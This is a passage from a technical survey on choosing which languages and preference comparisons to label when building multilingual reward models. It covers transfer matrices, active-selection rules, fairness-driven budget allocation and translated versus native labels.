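The full tool beat each feature used alone, but it uses the size and vocabulary of labelled datasets. A developer who has not yet bought any labels can use only the distances, and these barely beat the best single feature on two tasks.

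The results also show that intuition can be unreliable. For translation from Bengali, the best sources were Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Hindi ranked 27th and Marathi 41st, although both are related to Bengali. Lin, Chen and colleagues suspect that Turkish and Hungarian did well for many languages because their datasets were large and difficult.

LITMUS, a Microsoft tool described in *LITMUS Predictor* (Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues, 2022), proposes a labelling plan. It predicts a model's score in each target language from the number of labelled examples in every training language and from the target's pretraining data, grammatical features, distance from the training languages and vocabulary shared with them. The developer enters a budget and chooses whether to maximise the average score or the lowest one. The tool starts by giving every candidate language the largest allowed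 number of examples. It then removes examples step by step, keeping the plans with the best predicted scores, until the total fits the budget.

The predictions were accurate to within 1 point on average when the tool's training data included other results for the target language. For languages missing from that data, the average error was 4.6 to 9.9 points, depending on the task. Errors that large would make it hard to rank languages by reward accuracy, since Gureja and colleagues' averages for 23 languages spanned only about six points. Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues argue that the plans still work because the tool predicts trends correctly, but they report no test of the plans. They are more cautious about unseen languages in their companion paper, *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021).

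More computing has not removed the problem. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to search published results and predict missing scores. The agents' predictions were off by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Having results for a similar language helped only a little, with an average error of 9.0 points compared with 11.7 when the agents had results only for distant languages.

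### Whether closeness still predicts transfer

LangRank predates today's large language models, and LITMUS supports only multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a model from 2019. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of the method, covering ten tasks, but it also uses XLM-R and another older model. No single distance worked well on every task, and neither did always using English. On one topic-classification dataset, always choosing English lost 13% of the score that the best source language would have given, while averaging six distances lost 28%. On another, English lost 45%, the averaged distances lost 30%, and a ranking tool trained on earlier results for the same task lost only 10%. Nobody has a large collection of such results for reward models on which to train a similar tool.

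*ATLAS* (2025) measured transfer between 30 languages during pretraining and found more of it between languages that share a family or a script. The evidence for this pattern is weaker in later stages of training.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) reports on seven models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, trained on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are related to Arabic, showed no strong advantage over Japanese, Korean and French. In the model that improved most, accuracy rose by 44 points in Hebrew and 22 in Amharic, but also by 33 in French and 32 in Korean. After adjusting for how well each model did before training, the researchers found that the related languages gained about 8 points less than the others. The tests had only 100 questions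 per language, enough to reveal a strong advantage but too few to make small differences meaningful. The researchers conclude that training mainly taught the models how to answer in the required format.

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, also found no consistent link between transfer and linguistic similarity. They tested six small models that saw solved examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Transfer was better predicted by how similarly the model represented the two languages internally. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), similarity between the datasets predicted transfer better than similarity between the languages, and the most consistent predictor among the dataset measures was similarity in how often each label occurred. This suggests that preference labels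 may transfer better between languages whose users ask for similar things than between languages with similar grammar.

Distance can also look more useful than it is because distant languages are often ones the model knows badly. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained a small classifier to detect grammatical agreement from a model's internal representations in one language, then tested it on others. Across 17 languages, the correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.66. It weakened to −0.47 after excluding four languages where the classifier failed even when trained and tested on the same language. A developer should therefore check how well the base model handles a language before considering how closely it is related to others. For languages the model knows well, distance is a reasonable tie-breaker but not a substitute for measuring transfer.

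### A measured transfer matrix

A transfer matrix records how much training in each language improves results in every other. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) measured a large one with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. They trained each model in 11 languages separately and tested it in 14. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours the better attempts. The problems were puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. Software checked the answers, so the experiment involved no human preferences or reward model.

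The table shows part of the matrix, for training that rewarded reasoning in English. Each figure is the average gain in percentage points over the untrained models.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Russian | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Russian | 23.6 | 23.8 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
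| Bengali | 21.9 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 23.1 | 19.9 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

Training on English gave every language most of the gain it got from training on its own data. Transfer was weakest to Swahili and Telugu, which gained 17.3 and 18.9 points from English data but 32.2 and 31.2 from their own. English was also a poor source for transfer to other languages, and Spanish, Russian and Bengali all helped Telugu and Swahili more. Khanuja and colleagues found something similar in their trial on Indian languages, where 1,000 Hindi examples improved results more than 10,000 English ones did.

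The advantage of in-language data almost disappeared on kinds of puzzle that the models had not trained on. Swahili scores rose 7.4 points with Swahili training and 6.6 with Bengali training. The models may have learned more about solving particular puzzles in Swahili than about the language itself. Some Qwen models trained only on Swahili or Telugu also became much worse at tasks containing English text, which the averages hide.

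### Picking languages that cover the rest

With such a matrix, a developer can choose languages one at a time. Let *T_{s,l}* be the gain in language *l* from training on language *s*, and *w_l* the importance of language *l*. Suppose that each language benefits only from the best source among the chosen languages *S*. The value of the choice is then:

$$F(S)=\sum_l w_l\,\max_{s\in S}T_{s,l}$$

At each step, the developer adds the language that raises *F* most. English is already in the set, because the developer has English labels. With equal weights, the matrix gives these gains, summed over the six languages:

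| Candidate | Added to English | Added to English and Telugu | Added to English, Telugu and Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Russian | 10.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Bengali | 16.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Telugu | 18.4 | – | – |
| Swahili | 14.9 | 11.7 | – |

The first language to label is Telugu, followed by Swahili and then Spanish. Labeling Telugu adds 12.3 points in Telugu, 2.9 in Bengali and 3.2 in Swahili. Bengali initially ranks second but drops to last once Telugu is in the set, because Telugu labels already work fairly well for Bengali, even though the two languages belong to different families. A developer who ranked the candidates only once and labeled the top two would have chosen Telugu and Bengali, for a total gain of 24.7 points instead of the 30.1 from Telugu and Swahili.

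When costs are equal, choosing one language at a time always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain for a goal of this form, though it doesn't always find the best set. Here it finds the best pair and the best three. If setup or labels cost more in some languages, the developer can divide each candidate's gain by its cost.

The weights can change the order. If Spanish counts three times as much as each other language, its initial gain rises from 10.0 to 19.6 and it is labeled first. The best choice also depends on the goal. Swahili ranks highly only because labels in other languages do little for it, and adding it to English helps none of the other four. For a developer who will label just one language and mainly wants to help the unlabeled ones, Bengali is the best choice because it adds 8.0 points to the others, compared with 6.1 for Telugu.

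The method overstates what a fixed budget can achieve. Each row of the matrix comes from models trained entirely on one language, but three languages sharing a budget would each get only a third of it. Dobler and colleagues also trained models on an even mixture of all 11 languages for the same number of steps. These models gained 20.7 points in Swahili, hardly more than the 20.5 from training on Telugu alone. Over the 11 languages, the mixture gained an average of 23.5 points, compared with 23.2 for Spanish, the best single language. Spreading the budget helped much less here than in the question-answering experiment, where 500 examples per language did nearly as well as 4,500. A developer should therefore measure the matrix with about as many examples as each language would get.

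For preferences, the matrix would contain gains in reward accuracy. The developer could translate the same few thousand English comparisons into each candidate language, train a reward model on each version and test them all on small native test sets, so ten candidates would mean ten training runs. The results would show how well the task of judging answers carries over between languages, but not what native judgements would add. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides some evidence that such a matrix would be informative. Models trained to judge answers in English, Spanish or Basque did best in the language of their training, but training in another language still beat no training. With 100 native test comparisons per language, only large differences between candidates would be reliable. Methods such as DeMuX avoid some of this guesswork by choosing individual examples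 from a multilingual pool during labelling.

### When related languages have different norms

Building a transfer matrix from puzzles assumes that the right answer is the same everywhere, but preferences can differ even within one language. In Brazil, *você* is the ordinary word for "you", while in Portugal it can sound rude. A reward model that learned politeness from Brazilian annotators could give a low score to a reply that a Portuguese user would prefer. Hindi and Urdu share most of their everyday grammar, but blasphemy can be punishable by death in Pakistan, so a request for help with a joke about religion carries legal risks there that it doesn't carry in many other places. Transfer would look easy in both cases if it were predicted from typological distance.

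Some researchers separate preferences by country instead of language. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for seven countries, including mostly Spanish-speaking Chile and Mexico and mostly English-speaking Australia and New Zealand. *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020) also uses measures of cultural similarity to predict how well models transfer between languages on tasks that depend on social context, and suggests using the predictions to decide which language to annotate next.

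The choice of annotators can hide these differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports preferences collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, but the annotation company required all annotators to know some English, and they read their instructions in English. The paper warns that their preferences may not represent places where nobody speaks English. If bilingual people's preferences are closer to those of English speakers, their labels will make transfer from English look better than it is for people who don't speak English.

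A developer can test whether two communities agree before letting one language stand in for another. They show the same comparisons, carefully translated, to two annotators from each community. If tastes match, annotators from different communities should agree about as often as those from the same one. Let *a* be the agreement rate within each community and *a′* the rate between them. If annotators err independently, the share of comparisons on which the two communities prefer the same answer is:

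$$s=\frac{a'-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

With 65% agreement within each community and 55% between them, *s* is 0.67, so the communities prefer different answers in a third of comparisons. A ten-point drop in agreement is therefore a sign of a large difference in taste. With 400 comparisons (1,600 judgements), the test would reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more, which correspond to different preferences in at least almost a quarter of comparisons. It makes sense to spend those judgements on prompts about manners, family, religion and safety, because including mathematics and code would raise agreement and hide the differences that matter for this choice.

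## Selecting languages and comparisons while labelling is under way

Fitted curves and transfer matrices produce an allocation before most labels arrive. Active selection uses the current model to help choose each batch, so the allocation changes as the model learns. Researchers have tested active selection across languages on other tasks and on English preference data, but there appears to be no test on multilingual preference data.

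### The loop

1. The developer collects a large pool of unlabelled comparisons in every language. This is fairly cheap, because chatbots can write the answers.
2. Annotators label a small random seed in each language, and the developer trains the reward model on it together with the existing English comparisons.
3. The reward model scores both answers in every comparison in the pool, and a selection rule uses these scores to rank the comparisons.
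4. Annotators label a batch from the top of the ranking.
5. The developer retrains the model and goes back to step 3, until the money runs out or test accuracy stops rising.

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the comparisons where the model's predicted probability is closest to 50%. Suppose the pool has 1,000 comparisons each in Spanish, Korean and Swahili. The prediction lies between 40% and 60% for 100 of the Spanish comparisons, 200 of the Korean ones and 300 of the Swahili ones. A batch of 600 will then be 17% Spanish, 33% Korean and 50% Swahili, without anyone having chosen those shares. If the new labels make the model surer about Swahili, Swahili's share of the next batch will shrink. The shares also depend on how many comparisons each language has in the pool. If Spanish had 3,000, it would supply as many uncertain ones as Swahili at the same rate of uncertainty.

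### One model for all languages

Moniz, Patra and Gormley (2022), in *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models*, ran this loop with multilingual BERT on three tasks: finding names, classifying product reviews as positive or negative, and analysing sentence structure. Each task covered four or five widely used languages. For the reviews, they started with a seed of 300 examples and added three batches of 300.

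They spent the same budget in three ways: training a separate model for each language on an equal share of the labels, buying labels in one language only, and training a single model on all the languages and letting it draw each batch from any of them. The table averages the scores (out of 100) over all languages and all four rounds of training. English was the best choice for the single-language budget.

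| Task | English only, uncertain examples | Separate models, random examples | Separate models, uncertain examples | One model, random examples | One model, uncertain examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 72.1 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Reviews | 72.9 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Sentence structure | 67.5 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

For names and reviews, most of the improvement over separate models came from training one model on all the languages, which requires no active selection. Choosing uncertain examples added an average of 1.4 points for names and only 0.2 for reviews. These averages somewhat understate the effect because they include the seed round, which came before any selection. By the last round, the advantage for names was 2.3 points.

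In the name-finding task, active selection first favoured English and later shifted towards Spanish and German, where the model's scores were furthest below what the full training data would give. Moniz and colleagues credit this shift with bringing the languages level, but in their detailed results active selection raised all the scores and left the languages about as uneven as random selection did. After the last round, the four languages had reached 94% to 97% of their full-data scores with active selection, and 92% to 95% with random examples.

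### Labelling other languages on a target's behalf

A developer who can't hire annotators in some language can still use active selection to decide what to label elsewhere. Khanuja, Gowriraj and colleagues (2023), in *DEMUX*, tested a method for this, usually written DeMuX. It needs some unlabelled text in the target language and a large unlabelled pool in other languages, and it applies one of three rules:

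- **Distance** picks the examples whose internal representations are closest, on average, to those of the target text.
- **Uncertainty** picks the examples that the model finds hardest to decide. In classification, these are the ones where the two likeliest labels have almost the same probability.
- **The combined rule** finds the nearest neighbours of each target text and then takes the most uncertain of them.

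The combined rule relies on a correlation of more than 0.7 between the model's uncertainty about a target text and its average uncertainty about that text's neighbours. Reducing its uncertainty about the neighbours should therefore reduce its uncertainty about the target.

The DeMuX experiments started with three multilingual models trained on English, then added 10,000 labels in five rounds, or 5,000 for question answering. DeMuX beat the best baseline in 84% of cases. The baselines were random selection, an equal split across languages and, for one of the models, a labelling plan from LITMUS.

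However, the published results are for the rule that worked best on each task, which a developer would not know in advance. Even with the best rule, the average gain over equal shares was 1.8 points for identifying names and 0.6 for parts of speech (both using the combined rule), 1.7 for judging whether one sentence follows from another (using distance), and 0.4 for question answering (using uncertainty).

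DeMuX's choice of languages depended on the task. With Urdu as the target, it took 70% to 80% of its examples from Hindi for tagging parts of speech and for judging sentences. For recognising names, it favoured Farsi and Arabic (35% to 45%), whose scripts resemble Urdu's. A ranking by linguistic distance alone would have been the same for all three tasks.

The choice of examples within each language also mattered. Keeping DeMuX's language shares but picking the examples at random lowered the final scores by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

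With very small budgets, how well it worked to choose examples by uncertainty alone depended heavily on the task. For name-finding, this method scored 37.0 after one round of 100 labels, compared with 67.6 for equal shares and 80.5 for the combined rule. For judging sentences, it scored 73.8 with 100 labels, better than equal shares (71.2) and both other rules. Khanuja, Gowriraj and colleagues warn that the method can select distracting examples from languages very unlike the target. Preference data could behave like either task, so a developer with only a few hundred labels per language should not rely on uncertainty alone.

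### Which preference comparisons are informative

In all those tasks, an uncertain example usually has a correct label that the model has not yet learned. With preferences, the model may be uncertain because people disagree, so the rules need testing again on preference data.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the fact that the last layer of a reward model is linear. It multiplies each number in an answer's internal representation by a weight and adds up the results. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines those weights. For a batch *C*, it is the matrix:

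$$\mathcal{I}(C)=\sum_{i\in C}p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$$

Here Δ*ᵢ* is the difference between the representations of the two answers, and *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that the first wins. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the prediction is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A comparison is therefore informative if its outcome is uncertain and the representations of its two answers differ a lot.

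The rule is to look for the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant, which penalises repetition. In a model with two weights, two comparisons with Δ = (1, 0) and predictions of 50% give a determinant of 0, because neither contains any information about the second weight. Replacing one of them with a comparison that has Δ = (0, 1) and the same prediction raises the determinant to 0.0625.

This penalty does not automatically spread a batch over several languages. Both answers in a comparison are in the same language, so anything in the representation that depends only on the language cancels out in Δ. The rule therefore treats Swahili and Korean comparisons as distinct only if the model represents the difference between a good and a bad answer in another way in each language.

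Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two English datasets from Anthropic, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models, not people, supplied the labels. In each round, the rules picked between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000. The Fisher rule and a version of it that also accounts for labels already collected led to more accurate rankings of answers than the other rules, and their results varied less from run to run.

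Both versions did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Frequent retraining was practical because the team trained only a small network on top of fixed representations, which took a few minutes. The rule also depends on those representations being good, which is least likely in low-resource languages.

In another experiment, annotators could compare answers to different prompts, which improved all the rules. In a multilingual project, a bilingual annotator could compare a Swahili answer with an English one. Such labels might also help correct the constant score shift between languages.

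### Close calls and large gaps

The Fisher formula does not always favour close calls. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, equal to 1, so that the score difference *d* is also the difference between the representations. The information in a comparison is then *d*²*p*(1 − *p*):

| Score difference | Predicted probability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
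| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The maximum is at a difference of about 2.4. In this simple case, a comparison with a clear but not overwhelming favourite is worth more than ten near-ties. Real models have thousands of weights, and two answers can differ greatly but have similar scores, so the best difference will vary.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing answers with a large predicted gap in quality also works well in practice. For each prompt, 30 open models each wrote an answer, and a group of small networks scored them. The average score was the predicted quality, and the spread was the uncertainty. A rule then chose two answers, a language model judged which was better, and the networks trained on the result before the next batch.

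The table shows how much the final models improved over the starting model, in percentage points. The chatbots were trained with DPO, and their score is the average of four tests, including mathematics and instruction following. The reward models' score comes from a separate test. The team estimates that differences of less than 0.8 points for chatbots and 2 points for reward models may be noise.

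| How the rule picks two answers | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Always a large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, without a judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair whose gap could plausibly be largest | 12.0 | 33.9 |

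For chatbots, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either of the last two rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The saving in labels was only about a third for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset used without active selection.

The fixed Qwen pairs produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model, so developers should not use chatbot results to decide how to select reward-model data. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from variety. On Skywork, another set of prompts, which was curated for reward modelling, the original comparisons trained a better reward model than the actively chosen ones.

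*ActiveUltraFeedback* labels every prompt and chooses only which answers to compare, so it cannot change the share of each language. It leaves prompt selection and data for low-resource languages to future work. Many of the 30 models would write badly in a low-resource language or drift into English. Training on the pair with the largest quality gap might then teach the reward model little more than to recognise the right language.

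Active selection has also failed on preference data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit over random choice in online DPO, where the chatbot writes new answers throughout training. It tested only one strategy, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered the answer pairs by their difference in reward. The paper attributes the result to the extensive knowledge already in modern base models and the rich pool of answers the chatbot generates.

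There is even less evidence on selecting languages. Shen and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues used essentially English data, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses Anthropic's English comparisons, in batches of 50. *mR3* points out that earlier work on multilingual reward models did not examine how to select their training data. A developer who uses active selection across languages is therefore combining results on active selection in English with results on multilingual reward models, and the combination can fail in several ways.

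### How uncertainty misleads across languages

Ranking comparisons from all languages together works only if a 60% prediction means the same thing in each language. Zhou and colleagues found that scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. Suppose a reward model orders Korean answers as well as Spanish ones, but its score differences are half as large in Korean. A difference of 2 in Spanish gives a prediction of 88%, while the equivalent Korean comparison has a difference of 1 and a prediction of 73%. Korean comparisons will then fill the top of the ranking, although labelling them is no more useful to the model than labelling Spanish ones.

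The opposite error, in which a model is confidently wrong in a low-resource language, can do more harm because uncertainty sampling will skip the comparisons that would correct it. Ghosal and colleagues did not measure confidence, but the Bodo scores in their example about hotwiring a car imply a 77% chance that people prefer the unsafe answer. In a large pool, thousands of comparisons in other languages would be closer to 50%, so uncertainty sampling would choose those first. Only a random sample of Bodo comparisons would reliably expose the problem.

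Some uncertainty is real but useless. Two answers may be equally garbled, or equally good, or different in a way that divides people. More labels will not settle such a comparison. One way to recognise these cases is to train several reward models and check whether they disagree with each other. If model *k* of *K* predicts *p_k*, and *H* is the entropy of a prediction in bits, the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement is:

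$$H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

If every model predicts 50%, the formula gives 0 bits, and the comparison is probably a toss-up. If half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the formula gives 0.53 bits, and a label would show which models are right.

Shen and colleagues tested a version of this measure for whole batches, and it did worse than the Fisher rule. Reward models that share a base model may also share its mistakes in Bodo, so they can agree and still be wrong.

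Noisy annotators cause a related problem, because their errors keep the model uncertain, which sends more of the budget to the same annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind preference training, describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison, by estimating whose answer would be most informative. A developer could at least compare how often annotators agree in each language before treating high uncertainty as a reason to buy more labels.

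Batches that suit the algorithm may be too small for annotators. A batch of 125 comparisons over ten languages is about 12 per language, or two hours of work at ten minutes each. Annotators would then have to wait for the next batch, and many would take other jobs. Moniz and colleagues needed only three batches after the seed, and DeMuX used five, so a multilingual project can probably use a few large rounds. It can also label different languages in alternate rounds, so that each annotator gets several days of work at once.

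Finally, the labels will outlast the model used to choose them. Khanuja, Gowriraj and colleagues list this as a limitation of DeMuX, since a different model might need different examples. Melikidze and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because they chose comparisons using networks separate from the reward model they finally tested. A developer who expects to change base models should still choose a good share of the comparisons at random, since that choice doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses.

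### Funding the worst language

Measured accuracy is a safer guide than the model's confidence for dividing the annotation budget among languages. The method in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* keeps a fixed comparison set for each group. At every step, it finds the group with the highest loss on its set, draws a new training example from that group and updates the model.

The paper tests this on tables of personal and local data, not on languages. On 101,766 hospital records, the method reduced errors for the two oldest groups of patients, which had the highest error rates. On two smaller datasets, results also improved for the worst group but got worse for most of the others.

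To keep one hard group from using up the budget, the method can sample from the whole population with probability *p* and from the worst group otherwise. At *p* = 0, the whole budget goes to whichever group is currently worst, and at *p* = 1 the method is ordinary random sampling.

A second safeguard guarantees every group a minimum number of examples. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which each group must have at least *t*^ξ examples after *t* draws, where ξ is between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.5, the minimum is 100 after 10,000 draws. Once every group has its minimum, the next example goes to the group whose loss could plausibly be highest, given the uncertainty from small test sets. By the earlier margin formula, a language with 30% errors on 100 test comparisons could have an error rate as high as 39%. It would come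 before a language with 32% errors on 500 comparisons, where the upper limit is 36%.

Shekhar and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible result for the worst-performing group, but only if a model trained for one group does better on that group than on any other. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* argues that this condition often fails in practice. It would probably fail for languages too, since a reward model trained only on Santali comparisons might well remain more accurate in English. The proof therefore offers little assurance for languages, although the minimum is still useful.

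### A worked batch

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 labels per round in four languages. In this hypothetical example, the reward model's scores for Korean responses fall in too narrow a range, and its Santali predictions are often wrong despite high confidence scores.

| Language | Reward accuracy | Share of users | Labels under uncertainty alone | Random minimum | By share of users | To the worst language | Total with safeguards |
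|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88% | 50% | 160 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 250 |
| Korean | 80% | 30% | 620 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 190 |
| Swahili | 68% | 15% | 200 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 145 |
| Santali | 52% | 5% | 20 | 100 | 15 | 300 | 415 |

Selecting by uncertainty alone gives Korean most of the batch and Santali 20 labels, just over three hours of work. With the safeguards, each language first gets 100 labels. The developer then divides the other 600 equally between the worst language and the whole user population (*p* = 0.5). Swahili gets 145 labels, about three days of work for one annotator.

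The developer picks the first 100 comparisons in each language at random. For the remaining Spanish, Korean and Swahili labels, the reward model ranks comparisons only within each language. Korean's compressed scores then no longer matter, because halving every score difference changes the predictions but not their order. In Santali, the model is barely better than guessing, so the developer picks all 415 comparisons at random. Before any labelling, a fluent speaker of each language should check a sample for garbled answers and answers in the wrong language.

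Before training on the random labels, the developer can also check how often the current model agrees with them to get a rough, fresh estimate of its accuracy. The actively chosen labels can't be used this way, because the selection rule picks comparisons that are unusually hard or otherwise atypical.

If Santali's accuracy is still close to 50% after two rounds and 830 labels, the developer should try a different base model and give the extra 300 labels to Swahili.

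The developer may also want to test whether the ranking helps. Of the 1,000 labels, 285 come from ranked comparisons in Spanish, Korean and Swahili. In one round, the developer can buy another 285 random labels in the same proportions, train one model with each set and compare the models on the combined test sets. With 500 test comparisons per language, this would detect a difference of about two points, and the extra labels would still be useful for training. If the ranked labels show no advantage, the developer can drop the ranking and keep the language quotas.

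## When translated or model-made labels can replace native ones

Translated labels are a cheaper substitute for native ones, but they keep the English annotators' judgement and add any translation mistakes. A developer can also have a model label answers written in the target language, but these labels reflect preferences the model learned mostly from English.

Translation can change a judgement even between closely related languages. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), annotators marked phrases in which chatbots praise or contradict the user. A lead annotator first labelled English translations, and native speakers then corrected the labels on the original answers. Both German annotators decided that adjectives such as *bildhaft* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical") were not praise, although the English translations had looked like praise.

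### The cheapest mix of translated and manual data

Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat (2022), in *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning*, treat translated and manual examples the way economists treat machines and workers, as two inputs with different prices. With *T* translated and *M* manual examples, they assume that performance in a language is:

$$\Pi=a_{zs}+a_t\,T^{\alpha_t}+a_m\,M^{\alpha_m}$$

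Here *a_zs* is the score from English data alone, and exponents between 0 and 1 make each further example worth less than the last. A translated example costs *c_t* and a manual one *c_m*. In the cheapest mix, the next dollar brings the same gain from either kind:

$$\frac{a_t\,\alpha_t\,T^{\alpha_t-1}}{c_t}=\frac{a_m\,\alpha_m\,M^{\alpha_m-1}}{c_m}$$

Rearranging this shows how many manual examples should accompany *T* translated ones:

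$$M^{\,1-\alpha_m}=\frac{c_t}{c_m}\cdot\frac{a_m\,\alpha_m}{a_t\,\alpha_t}\cdot T^{\,1-\alpha_t}$$

Ahuja and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on 3,080 combinations of English, translated and manual data in eight languages, then fitted the formula to the question-answering results. The table shows the gains their fitted curves imply, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | All 3,696 English examples translated | All translated, with only 2,000 English examples | 1,000 manual examples |
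|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.4 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Bengali | 0.2 | 2.5 | 18.3 |
| Finnish | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Indonesian | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Korean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Russian | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| Telugu | 0.0 | 1.6 | 33.8 |

Translation helped more when English data was scarce. Reward model developers already have plenty of English comparisons, so the first column is closer to their situation.

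For Swahili, the best ratio of manual to translated examples was about 3.2 when a translation cost a tenth as much as a manual example, and 0.08 when it cost a hundredth as much. Manual data gets most of the money in both cases (97% and 89%), even though translated examples outnumber manual ones in the second. Both ratios assume that the two exponents are equal. With the exponents the team fitted for Swahili, the ratios at 1,000 translated examples are about 1.6 and 0.04, and manual data gets 94% and 80% of the money.

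### Whether some manual data is always worth buying

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the cheapest mix always includes some manual data, as long as translation costs anything at all. Their formula largely guarantees this. The gain from one more manual example is:

$$\frac{a_m\,\alpha_m}{M^{\,1-\alpha_m}}$$

With an exponent below 1, this grows without limit as *M* approaches zero, so the first manual example is worth buying at any price. The same is true of the first translated example wherever *a_t* is above zero. The experiment's main contribution is the finding that the fitted *a_t* was practically zero in four of the eight languages, while the fitted *a_m* was well above zero in all of them.

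The Swahili curve shows how badly the formula behaves at small numbers, since it implies that three manual examples help as much as 3,696 translated ones. A curve with a finite slope at the start is more believable:

$$a'\left[(M+k)^{\alpha_m}-k^{\alpha_m}\right]$$

Suppose *k* is 1,000, and *a′* is set so that 1,000 manual Swahili examples give the same total gain as before. If a translation costs a hundredth as much as a manual example, the developer should now translate all the English examples before buying any manual ones. "Always" is therefore wrong, but the exception is small, because those translations cost only as much as 37 manual examples. Any money left over should still go to manual data.

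Setup costs are a more serious exception. If recruiting and training annotators costs $5,000, a developer with $4,000 for a language can only translate. A developer with $6,000 must decide whether $1,000 worth of native labels would improve the reward model enough to justify the $5,000 setup cost.

These numbers come from a task with clear answers, and the fitted formula's root-mean-square error was 5.8 points, more than the whole estimated benefit of translation. Still, other results point the same way. Debnath and colleagues gained 17 points by adding 500 native examples per language to translated questions, and Hong and colleagues found that small reward models trained on translated comparisons did worse than those trained on the English originals. Native preference labels are noisier than answers to factual questions, so the first thousand would probably help a reward model less than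 the table suggests.

### Labels from a model trained on English preferences

The score inside DPO can also serve as a source of new labels. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* takes a chatbot trained with DPO on English comparisons and uses its score to label answers in other languages:

1. The researchers translate 3,000 English prompts, and the chatbot writes ten answers to each in the target language.
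2. The chatbot scores each answer against the English prompt, with an added instruction to answer in the target language. A penalty lowers the scores of long answers.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a comparison, and DPO trains the chatbot on these comparisons.
4. The improved chatbot goes through the same steps once more.

Keeping the prompt in English seems to help. Across Spanish, Russian, German and French, labels made with an English prompt agreed with GPT-4o 65% of the time, compared with 56% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer. When the chatbot translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement was 47%, no better than guessing. A reward model trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena reached 62%. However, the test used only 100 comparisons per language, all between answers that the English-prompt method had picked as best and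 worst, which favours that method.

The next table shows how often the trained chatbot, based on Llama 3 8B, beat GPT-4 Turbo in lower-resource languages, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

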